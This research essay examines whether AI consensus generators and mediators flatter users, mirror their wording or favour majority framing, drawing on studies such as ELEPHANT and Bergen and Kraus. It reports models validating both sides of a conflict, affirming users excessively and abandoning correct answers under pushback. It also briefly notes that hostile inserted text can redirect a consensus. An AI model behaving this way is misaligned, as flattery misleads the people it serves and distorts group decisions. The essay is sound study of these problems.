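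*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) measures whose words last in discussions among mixed groups of people and AI agents. The study identifies the words that appear in all of the last five rounds of a discussion, then scores how much they came from the people or the agents, adjusting for how many of each were in the group. It scores ideas separately, because an agent can steer a group towards an idea without supplying the words for it.

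For group statements, a simple measure is each participant's phrase share:

phrase share = statement phrases found in this person's opinion and in no one else's ÷ all distinctive phrases in the statement

Suppose four people discuss whether the council should close the high street to cars, and a consensus generator writes this (the opinions and the statement are invented):

> We want children to walk to school without breathing fumes. Shops need customers who drive, and nobody wants buses sent down our road.

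The statement has 19 phrases, where a phrase is any run of three words within a sentence, excluding runs that come from the question.

| Person | Position | Opinion | Phrases found only here | Phrase share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | For | My kids could walk to school without breathing fumes. | 4 | 21% |
| Tom | For | Exhaust gets into pupils' lungs on their way in. | 0 | 0% |
| Grace | Against | Most of my customers drive, so I'd lose trade. | 0 | 0% |
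| Owen | Against | Buses will just be sent down our road instead. | 2 | 11% |

The other 13 phrases, or 68 per cent, are the generator's own. Nadia and Tom make much the same point, and the statement expresses it in Nadia's words. The statement also includes Grace's point, but none of her phrases.

Phrase share therefore tracks only wording, so a researcher would need to check separately whose points are in the statement. A statement can include someone's point without using their words, or keep a phrase but lose its point, as happened with Derek's phrase in the voting-age example. Over hundreds of groups, though, phrase share could show whether the wording keeps coming from the same sort of participant, such as members of the majority or people who write fluently.

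It also needs two corrections. Someone who writes more has more phrases that could be copied, so the researcher should calculate the fraction of each person's phrases that appear in the statement. All four opinions here are nine words long, and four of Nadia's seven phrases appear. Some matches are just common wording. To estimate how many, the researcher could compare the statement with opinions from a different group that discussed the same question, much as Eberstadt compared replies with unrelated turns. If people in that group also wrote "walk to school", that match is weak evidence of copying from Nadia.

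### An experiment to separate fidelity from flattery

If Nadia likes the statement above, she may like it because it includes her point or because it uses her words. The two usually go together, so an experiment has to separate their effects.

The researcher would reword Nadia's opinion without changing its meaning, perhaps as "My children could go to class on foot and breathe clean air." Nadia and some independent readers would confirm that it still says what she meant. The consensus generator would then write one set of statements from her original opinion and another from the paraphrase, with the other three opinions unchanged. Each set would need many statements because the generator's output varies between attempts. If the first set tends to use "breathing fumes" and the second "breathe clean air", the generator is copying wording.

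Nadia would then rate statements from both sets without knowing which was which. The other members would rate them too, in case one set was simply better written. Suppose Nadia gives the statements based on her own words 5.8 out of 7 on average and those based on the paraphrase 5.2, while the others give 5.0 and 4.9. The value to Nadia of her own wording is then

(5.8 − 5.2) − (5.0 − 4.9) = 0.5 points

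That half-point still wouldn't prove flattery, because Nadia's words may carry a shade of meaning that the paraphrase lost, or they may help her notice that her point is there. The researcher could test this by adding statements that use her phrase but drop her point, such as "Some children already walk to school without breathing fumes, so the street should stay open." If Nadia rates such a statement higher than a paraphrase of it without her phrase, she is responding to the wording even though the statement doesn't represent her view.

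A researcher could also test this without participants by keeping the statement fixed and giving the personalised reward model the paraphrase of Nadia's opinion instead of her original words. If predicted agreement falls across many such swaps, the model has learned to favour shared wording, and the simulated election will favour it too. The test would not show whether Nadia herself likes statements that repeat her words.

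Nobody appears to have published the paraphrase experiment using the public Habermas Machine data. Tessler and colleagues ran the closest test with human ratings, on 245 people in 50 groups. Participants wrote critiques of a statement, then ranked revisions from a version of the machine that had received the critiques and a version that had not. They preferred the revisions that drew on their critiques, even after the researchers adjusted for length. But those revisions could have answered the participants' objections, repeated their phrases, or both.

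Other researchers have used such data for different purposes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures how ambiguous the machine's group statements are. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to study how hostile text inserted into the input can redirect a consensus. Inserting such text changes the input's content, not only its wording.

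The public data would allow a weaker test now. A copy posted online as the *Habermas Machine Dataset* lists files of participants' comparisons between candidate statements, their rankings and their ratings. A researcher could use them to check whether people tend to rank a statement higher when it contains more of their own phrases. But a statement with more of a participant's phrases will usually contain more of their argument too. Statistical controls for similarity of meaning would help only imperfectly, and none of the original participants rated a statement written from a paraphrase of their opinion.

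## Do AI mediators validate each side's picture of itself?

An AI system that prepared people for mediation affirmed them about twice as often as human mediators did. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built the system for pre-mediation, where a mediator privately helps one party work out what they want before everyone meets. Caucus mediation starts in much the same way, so this is the closest thing to a direct measurement of flattery by an AI mediator. However, the count included every kind of affirmation, not just praise for someone's character.

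### Preparing one roommate for a dispute

In the first study, 38 students imagined sharing a home with two people who disagreed with them about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked to a mediator for eight to ten minutes, 20 of them to the AI and 18 to a professional. The AI had no information about what the imagined roommates wanted.

The AI was a chain of four modules, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. One estimated the student's preferences and mood, one held the conversation, one approved or rejected each message before the student saw it, and one wrote a report for a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus gave these modules instructions but did not train them on anyone's ratings. Any habit of affirming people therefore came from the instructions or from OpenAI's training, not from training on a group's approval.

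GPT-4o flagged affirming content in the transcripts, and a human coder removed the false positives. By this count, 36.6 per cent of the AI's messages affirmed the student, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Students often commented that the AI was "too positive".

In one exchange, a student who didn't want to dust or vacuum worried that the roommates would see this as avoiding work. The AI recommended raising the worry openly, partly because this "shows you're thinking about the group, not just yourself". The advice is reasonable, but the student had mentioned only a fear of looking lazy, and the AI added the concern for the group.

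The students also rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 among those who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a human professional. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as entrenchment and the fall as flexibility, since a person who cares less about quiet hours is more able to trade them for something else. Affirmation may have caused the difference, but the AI and the professionals differed in many other ways. A rating can also rise because a good conversation helped someone realise what matters to them.

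The students' trust in the mediator did not reflect these differences. It rose about as much with the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5) as with the professionals (from 3.09 to 3.73). A developer who looked only at trust would have concluded that the two were doing the same job.

For the second study, Bergen and Kraus recruited 22 more students and revised the AI's instructions. They told it to affirm people only when this would help the negotiation, challenge vague answers, test whether the student's hopes were realistic, and ask questions such as what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. Affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the professionals' rate. The critic, which now had stricter criteria, rejected 22.2 per cent of draft messages, up from 2.6 per cent.

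Bergen and Kraus think the first critic rejected so little because it judged messages one at a time, and the kind remarks were excessive only over a whole conversation. The prompts in their appendix suggest a simpler reason as well. The first critic's instructions favoured messages that challenged the student, but only the second critic's instructions told it to reject pure validation. Both versions of the conversation prompt also asked the AI to welcome people warmly and affirm their progress at the end, so some of the affirmation was requested.

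Students may have built somewhat less rapport with the less affirming AI. Their confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but their trust rose only from 3.00 to 3.41, which was not statistically significant. With 22 people, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

The evidence has other limits besides the small samples. Bergen and Kraus never compared the two versions of the AI directly, so they can't be sure the new prompts caused the drop. They report no importance ratings for the second study, and those ratings might have shown whether students became more flexible when the AI affirmed them less. Because the roommates never joined a session, nobody knows whether the affirmed students would have reached worse agreements. The AI also talked to only one party to each dispute, so it could not tell two opponents that they were both being reasonable.

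Some affirmation is part of the job, as the professionals' 18.9 per cent suggests. Clinicians quoted in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) disagreed about how much is useful when an AI responds to a client. One stressed that validation helps when the situation needs it, while another objected that agreement "can hinder because it doesn't challenge thinking". Several said it depended on timing, and that support should come first and challenge later. A group statement can't leave the challenge for later, so any challenge has to appear alongside the support.

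A mediator can also calm people without complimenting them. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some disputes had no mediator. In the rest, either GPT-5 or an untrained human mediated and could write to both sides at once. After GPT-5's messages, negative emotion in the sellers' replies fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators' messages produced no significant fall. GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans.

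Hale and Gratch did not measure flattery. One message they print restates what the buyer and the seller each want, then offers two possible deals, without praising either party. Compliments may be less useful to a mediator when both parties read the same message, but a few printed examples aren't enough to establish that.

### Hearing the same conflict from both sides

Much larger studies have measured how chatbots affirm people who ask for advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark, or standard set of tests, on Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a flattering reply protects. Cheng and colleagues put 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o to compare the replies with ones that people had written:

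| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that models and people often make different moral judgments, so a gap between them doesn't necessarily come from flattery. If a model judges it acceptable to leave rubbish in a park, it may reassure a litterer without flattering them, and would give the park keeper the same answer.

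Cheng and colleagues dealt with this problem by presenting the same conflict from each side. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose authors the community had cleared. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. Each model then gave a short verdict on each version, and its score was

two-sided affirmation = pairs in which both tellers hear "not at fault" ÷ all pairs

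The models averaged 48 per cent, ranging from 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. When the models could answer freely, they validated both tellers in 60 per cent of pairs and accepted both tellers' framing in 76 per cent.

Agreeing with both sides of a dispute is stronger evidence of flattery than agreeing with only one. Suppose a model tells a student that it's fair to demand silence after ten o'clock. It may be flattering the student, or its training may have left it with strict standards about noise. If it then tells the noisy roommate that the demand is unfair, its answer depends on who is asking, because any consistent view about noise, even an eccentric one, would favor the same side both times.

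The test has three weaknesses. The models had to choose between two verdicts, although in some quarrels both people behave reasonably. The rewriting can also change more than the point of view. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she had a "much-needed night" out with coworkers. A judge who heard only one of these accounts could believe it in good faith. Finally, a model that ignored the stories and cleared half of all tellers at random would clear both tellers in 25 per cent of pairs.

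Another result in the same paper helps to separate flattery from gullibility. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the person in the conflict was no longer the user:

| Model | Clears both sides: first person | Third person | Validates both sides: first person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
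| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The verdicts hardly changed. These models mostly sided with whoever's point of view the story took, even when that person wasn't there to be flattered. But emotional validation fell sharply, so much of it depended on talking to that person.

This gives some reason to expect less validation from a consensus generator than from a chatbot. The generator receives Derek's opinion on the voting age as a document about him, alongside four others, and doesn't reply to him personally. It also has every side's account, so it can't be misled by having only one. But Derek will read and rate the statement, and a system trained on such ratings could still learn to address him.

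Preference data suggest a slight bias towards validating replies. When Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones. In a second dataset of 10,000 pairs, the figures were 5 and 4 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant. Accepting the user's framing made no significant difference in either dataset.

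A researcher could adapt the paired test to group statements by changing one opinion at a time. In the voting-age example, they would keep the other four opinions and replace Derek's with something careless, such as "Teenagers are idiots. Keep it at 18." If the statement still credits the cautious members with "wisdom and long experience", the compliment doesn't depend on what Derek wrote. The researcher could then restore Derek's opinion and make the supporters' opinions careless. If the generator calls both sides thoughtful every time, it is validating people's pictures of themselves, because a generator that acknowledged only the reasons people gave would write less about the careless side.

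### How 2026 models score

Newer models have mostly done better on the paired test, but the results depend heavily on how people access the model. In the spring of 2026, Klem and Peters gave four models 1,000 of the paired conflicts for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They sent the stories through each company's API, the connection for software developers, and through its consumer app. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides.

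| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

When Klem and Peters used the API, three of the models scored below the 25 per cent that random verdicts would produce, and all three scored much worse in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that one explanation is the hidden instructions companies add to consumer apps, often to make the conversation warmer. Their design couldn't test this explanation, and DeepSeek scored better in the app than through the API.

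A developer would normally build a consensus generator through an API and write its instructions from scratch, so neither column predicts its behaviour exactly. The instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the paired test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. The model cleared both sides in 24.6 per cent of pairs with no special instructions, 19.4 per cent when told to put accuracy before agreement, 40.7 per cent when told to be gently agreeable, and 62.7 per cent when told to put agreement first.

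The figures for validation and framing are less reliable than those for verdicts, because a language model has to judge each reply. In a check of 100 replies by Klem and Peters, one human reader judged that 31 per cent accepted the user's framing, the other 36 per cent, and GPT-4o 53 per cent. GPT-4o also found more validation than either reader, and its agreement with each of them on validation was only modestly better than chance. Cheng and colleagues had found much closer agreement between GPT-4o and their own annotators. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, found that another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched human scores well for validation but not for framing. Scores from an automated judge are therefore safer to use for comparing two versions of one system than for measuring how much that system flatters people.

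Rankings also change with the measure. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), ten models responded to 20 real conflicts from work and private life, then scored one another's replies for excessive validation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored highest, although a smaller Gemini model had done best on the paired test. Private conflicts drew more validation than conflicts at work, so excessive validation may be less of a problem in citizens' assemblies than in family mediation.

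### When praise backfires

Training on approval won't teach a system to compliment people unless they like the compliments. Naveed and Fain tested this with 200 people, who each talked with one of four AI personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. People rated the accuracy-first persona lowest. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic persona. For trust, it scored 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions.

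The accuracy-first persona was also more reliable in a separate test, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. It finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic persona. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap.

But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher on respect, satisfaction or trust than the model without special instructions. If the same holds for group statements, selecting for approval would make a curt system about as warm as an ordinary chatbot, but no warmer. The comparison is imperfect, because the accuracy-first persona pointed out flaws in people's reasoning, which group statements seldom do. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the AI expressed it.

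In other experiments, Yu and Rau showed about 1,000 people replies to someone in a conflict, written at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for the neutral or politely supportive replies and fell as replies became more critical or more gushing. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in private conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most gushing replies.

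The participants in that experiment read about somebody else's conflict, whereas Naveed and Fain's discussed their own opinions. People may find flattery easier to spot when it is aimed at others. If so, flattery suits a group statement poorly, because every member also reads the compliments to the other side. Amira might enjoy reading that her side cares about the next generation but wince at the praise for Derek's "wisdom and long experience".

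Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise from agreement. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved towards the person's opinion or kept giving both sides. Afterwards, people rated how authentic it seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Moves towards the person's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
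|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Praise made the AI's agreement look fake. One person compared the complimentary, agreeable version to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. People who found the AI more authentic tended to trust it more, so combining praise with agreement reduced trust somewhat by making the AI seem less authentic. But the complimentary versions also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was also associated with higher trust.

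The statistical evidence for the interaction was only moderate (p = 0.033), and the two tones may not have differed much in practice. People rated the complimentary versions 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 on qualities such as being encouraging and friendly. Sun and Wang also chose a topic with little political controversy, so a debate about immigration might have gone differently.

A group statement usually gives several views, so one that includes a compliment most resembles the complimentary version that kept giving both sides. People found that version fairly authentic, and some said they liked having their view acknowledged before they read another. Readers might therefore be less suspicious of vague praise for a thoughtful group than of praise in a statement that simply agrees with them.

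People found the neutral version that agreed with them the most authentic, though only slightly more so than the complimentary, balanced one. One man noticed that it was agreeing with him but doubted that anyone had programmed it to, because he thought he was making good points. In the spoken conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), sycophancy affected how people experienced the exchange but not how much they changed their opinions. But a consensus generator only has to write statements people endorse, and quiet agreement may win more endorsement than compliments do.

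## Do the statements favour the majority's way of seeing the issue?

In a divided group, a sentence that leans towards one side will usually lose some approval from the other. Suppose Amira, Callum and Priya want to lower the voting age and Derek and Joan don't. If a sentence raises each supporter's rating by one point and lowers each opponent's by one, the average rating across the five people rises by 0.2 points. A sentence with the opposite effect lowers the average by 0.2. A system trained to maximise average approval will therefore select the sentence that pleases the three supporters, even though it counts everyone's rating equally.

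An election can favour the majority more strongly, because it ignores how much people care. Suppose a draft gains 0.2 points with each of the three supporters and loses 0.5 with each of the two opponents. Average approval falls by 0.08, but the draft still beats its rival by three votes to two. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call "inherently majoritarian" in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They would prefer a rule that gives minorities some veto power. In their example, a model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and the voters find the neutral ones interchangeable.

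Selection doesn't always favour the majority, though. When the larger side is split between two drafts, the smaller side's votes can decide which one wins. How far the statements lean towards the majority in practice therefore has to be measured.

### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues measured which way the group statements leaned with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they encoded one sentence that agreed with a proposal, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagreed. They then scored every opinion and group statement by its position along the line between the two. The scores of participants' opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions participants had given on a rating scale. For 96 per cent of the group statements, the score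 fell within the range of scores for the group's own opinions.

The researchers then modelled each statement's score as a mixture of the two sides' opinions. In simplified form:

statement's position = w × minority's average position + (1 − w) × majority's average position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The minority weight was 0.29 in the machine's initial statements and 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, in the statements revised after participants wrote critiques.

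To see what these weights mean, suppose that the majority's average position is +0.6 on the "agree" side and the minority's is −0.4:

0.29 × (−0.4) + 0.71 × 0.6 ≈ 0.31

0.36 × (−0.4) + 0.64 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24

A statement midway between the two sides would be at +0.1, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. Both statements are therefore closer to the majority, and the revision moves about a third of the way from the initial statement to the midpoint.

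A weight equal to the minority's share is easy to defend, since it puts the statement at the average of everyone's positions. But a system designed only to maximise approval might put it there too. If each person's approval falls with the square of the distance between the statement and their own position, average approval is highest at the average position. If approval falls in proportion to distance, average approval is highest at the position of the median member, who belongs to the majority, and the minority's weight could drop to zero. The result of 0.29 therefore counts against the harshest kind of majority rule, but it doesn't show whether the system was representing people or pleasing them, because both goals can produce the same number here.

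The weights are also averages across groups. If the minority had no influence in half the groups and a weight of 0.58 in the other half, the average would still be 0.29. Chooi and colleagues make a similar objection and want a guarantee that holds for every group.

The rise to 0.36 is the better evidence that the machine doesn't just follow the larger side. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. The weight alone can't show whether this is good mediation or a habit of giving way to whoever complains, like the one Yao and colleagues found in models that dropped correct answers when a user objected.

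### Can borrowed words change the score?

Encoders of this kind often fail to separate what people think from how they word it. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, had GPT-4o rewrite 875 real opinions in two ways. One version kept most of the words but reversed the stance, and the other kept the stance but changed the words. An encoder that captured stance would place the original closer to the version with the same stance. Sentence-T5-XL, from the same family as the encoder that Tessler and colleagues used, did so only 48.3 per cent of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Three other popular encoders did so between 6 and 27 per cent of the time.

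The same encoders had seemed to work on ordinary data from deliberation platforms. Given a participant's own opinion and two other statements, Sentence-T5-XL correctly picked, 65.2 per cent of the time, the statement the participant preferred. Blair and colleagues explain that people who agree tend to use the same words, so an encoder can often get the right answer by matching vocabulary.

The position axis is probably less vulnerable to this problem than a general measure of similarity, because it keeps only differences between "agree" and "disagree". Blair and colleagues corrected one of Sentence-T5-XL's errors by keeping only certain directions in the encoder's numbers. But they learned those directions from people's votes on the topic, whereas Tessler and colleagues drew their axis between two sentences. The correlation of 0.64 also leaves about 59 per cent of the variation in people's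 stated positions unexplained.

Mirroring might raise the minority weight without changing a statement's position. For example, a revised statement on the voting age could borrow Derek's line about voting however his dad told him to, but still recommend 16. It would then resemble Derek's opinion more closely, and its score might move towards his. Researchers could check for this by rewording the minority's phrases in the revised statements and recalculating the weights. If the minority weight fell from 0.36 back towards 0.29, part of the rise came from wording.

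Another measurement makes the machine look much worse, but it is weak evidence. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instructed a language model to write from each participant's viewpoint and measured how improbable a given group statement was under that model. They scored each statement by its worst result in the group, with lower scores being better. On three cases from the Habermas Machine data, the machine's original statements averaged 15.69 and Blair and Larson's best method averaged 2.87.

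That method, however, searched for text that would score well on this measure. The same small Llama model both wrote and scored the method's statements, while Chinchilla wrote the machine's. Blair and Larson acknowledge that this may explain the machine's poor score. Also, the participant with the worst score doesn't necessarily belong to the minority.

### Which way opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their positions before and after deliberation. About 77 per cent of rounds in the main experiments began with some disagreement. Across three sets of participants, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers took the minority's gains as a sign that the statements "did not simply flatter the majority".

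This is a weak inference, because minorities can grow by chance. Suppose three people face two, and each has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides at random. The minority will grow in about 22 per cent of rounds and the majority in about 14 per cent, because the majority has more people to lose. The 10 per cent is invented, and real participants could also move to or from a neutral position. But minority gains of roughly the size that Tessler and colleagues observed could occur even if every statement favoured the majority.

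The calculation also implies that random switching would help minorities more often than majorities. The opposite happened, so people probably did move towards the majority. Participants' ratings also shifted in that direction on average. This doesn't prove flattery, because three people can usually supply more arguments than two, and some participants may have been persuaded by good arguments.

Tessler and colleagues also considered whether people had moved towards the majority simply because they kept reading statements on its side. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion. This share did not predict how far people moved towards the majority (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07). They concluded that the contents of the statements, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view, had caused the shift.

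The test made it hard for a statement to count as majority-leaning. In a group split three to two, the median person normally belongs to the majority, so a statement had to go further than that person's position to count. If all three members of the majority were at +0.6, a statement at +0.31 would count as leaning the other way. If the contents caused the shift, how the statements described the issue may have contributed.

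The minority weights therefore support the researchers' conclusion better than the opinion shifts do. They show that the machine didn't adopt the majority's position wholesale, but not that it avoided flattering the majority. A statement can make concessions to the minority on what to do and still praise the majority, or describe the whole issue as the majority sees it.

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

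*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of much larger groups, found that language models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models summarise samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, including on how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

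To study minorities, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would do good or harm, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, some participants said that their opinion differed from most Americans'. Second, an algorithm looked for opinions whose meaning was unusual among people who took the same stance on tariffs or raised similar themes about AI. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored for representation than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

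| Who counts as a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who think they differ from most Americans | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose opinions have an unusual meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The researchers repeated the second analysis on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each. Unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, while opinions chosen at random scored only 0.001 lower. The gap appeared in every model, but it is small. On the five-point scale that the human raters used, 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points and 0.08 to about 0.6 points.

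Neither definition identifies the smaller side of a dispute. The two groups overlapped by less than 10 per cent. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The person who wrote it may have agreed with hundreds of others that tariffs are good, but for a reason that hardly anyone else gave.

Some of this gap may reflect good summarising. For example, a summary for policymakers can probably leave out that another participant uses AI to help ferment kombucha. The scores also depend on the judge model, whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.5. It might detect common opinions in a summary more easily than unusual ones, which would produce a gap even if the summary covered both equally well. The comparison with random opinions doesn't rule this out.

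These results don't contradict the Habermas Machine's, because the two studies differ in at least three ways that could matter:

- **Group size.** A statement for five people has room for everyone's main point, but a summary of a thousand opinions doesn't.
- **Selection.** In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, a draft that ignores Derek will probably lose his vote. The 18 models only received a prompt asking for a summary, and nobody selected their output by predicted approval. They may also have brought a bias of their own, since, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*, minority viewpoints are often scarce in the text that models learn from.
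- **Position and coverage.** Tessler and colleagues measured where a statement stood between two sides, while the later study measured whether it contained a person's view. A statement could recommend keeping the voting age at 18 and mention neither Derek's reason nor Joan's. It could also report both reasons in full and then recommend 16.

A researcher could separate these explanations by having the prompted models write statements for the Habermas Machine's groups of five, then scoring both sets of statements for position and coverage. If the prompted models also gave minorities proportional weight, the machine's special training would explain less of the result.

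### The same position in different terms

Neither study measured framing. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) uses a 1993 definition by Entman, a scholar of political communication. Under this definition, a text frames an issue by making some aspects of it more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy.

Two invented statements on the voting age show how framing can change while the position stays the same. One describes the issue as Amira, Callum and Priya do:

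> Sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax, and they will live longest with today's decisions, but they have no say in them. We should let them vote in local elections. The age for general elections should stay at 18 for now, so schools and councils should find other ways to hear their views.

The other begins from Derek and Joan's concerns:

> People should vote when they can make up their own minds, and many 16-year-olds would still follow their parents. The age for general elections should stay at 18 for now. We should let 16-year-olds vote in local elections, so they get into the habit before more is at stake.

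Entman's four elements show where the statements differ:

| Element | In the majority's terms | In the minority's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Young people have no say | Some voters aren't ready |
| Cause | The voting age shuts them out | Parents' influence and lack of practice |
| Moral judgment | People affected by a decision deserve a voice | A vote should be a person's own |
| Remedy | 16 for local elections, 18 for general ones | 16 for local elections, 18 for general ones |

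A perfect measure of position would give both statements the same score, because they recommend the same thing. But the choice between them affects what the group will discuss if it meets again. The statement in the majority's terms leads to the question of how soon 16-year-olds can vote in general elections, while the one in the minority's terms leads to the question of how anyone could tell that they are ready. Derek might endorse either statement today and still be at a disadvantage in that later discussion.

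Tessler and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their 2026 paper. They call their measure of position imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue, which a mixture of the original opinions can't capture. They also recommend that the candidate drafts explore different framings. If all 16 drafts treat the voting age as a matter of who gets a say, Derek can't vote for his own question. Blair and Larson describe this as a new kind of agenda control, because nobody can see why the model emphasises some parts of people's opinions over others.

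### How researchers could code framing

News researchers have long coded frames by hand, though they disagree about what a frame is. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) repeats an older description of the concept as "notoriously slippery". One widely used scheme, the Media Frames Corpus, has 15 general labels, such as morality, economics, and health and safety. In *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), two annotators applied labels from this tradition to news articles and chose each article's most prominent frame.

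General labels are probably too coarse for group statements. Both statements about the voting age might get the same label, such as "fairness" or "politics". Frames made for a particular issue would work better, such as "Economic Burden" and "Humanitarian Crisis", which *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025) gives as examples for immigration.

Measuring tone wouldn't be enough either. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of news interviews and product reviews in 14.5 to 16 per cent of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. But the study classified framing only as positive, neutral or negative. Both statements about the voting age are mildly positive about letting 16-year-olds vote locally, so they could easily get the same label.

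For a consensus generator, coders could first note what each participant's opinion treats as the problem, its cause and the moral issue, then draw up a short list of frames for each question. Other coders, who didn't know which side was larger, would then choose the main frame of each group statement. The list would need an option for a frame that neither side had used, because a mediator sometimes helps most by finding one. For example, Joan's worry about turnout and Priya's wish for better teaching might both fit a statement about how people learn to vote.

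Suppose the coders found that 80 per cent of statements on the voting age were about who gets a say. The wording of the question or the model's own tendencies might produce this frame whatever the majority thought. To show that the model favours the majority, the researchers would have to compare groups in which most people supported changing the voting age with groups in which most opposed it. If the figure were 80 per cent in both, the frame wouldn't depend on the majority, but if it were only 30 per cent in the groups mostly opposed, the frame would be changing with the majority's view.

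Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly that suits this comparison, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, including ones on immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. On some of these questions, different groups presumably had majorities on opposite sides.

A generator may also adopt the majority's frame because it is the most common one in its prompt. The coders could isolate the effect of approval by comparing the winning statements with the drafts that lost. If 60 per cent of all drafts used the majority's frame but 80 per cent of the winners did, the difference would be due to the simulated election.

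## What changes when several audiences must be pleased at once?

A mediator who talks to each side privately can flatter both without either hearing what the other was told. Everyone reads the same group statement, so praise for one side may annoy the other. The Habermas Machine collects opinions privately but returns a single text, whereas Bergen and Kraus's system for preparing people for mediation talked to one party at a time. Future mediators may combine private conversations with group statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that an AI could coach participants individually before the group deliberates, and warn that any interaction that builds rapport increases the risk of manipulation.

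### The same compliment in two channels

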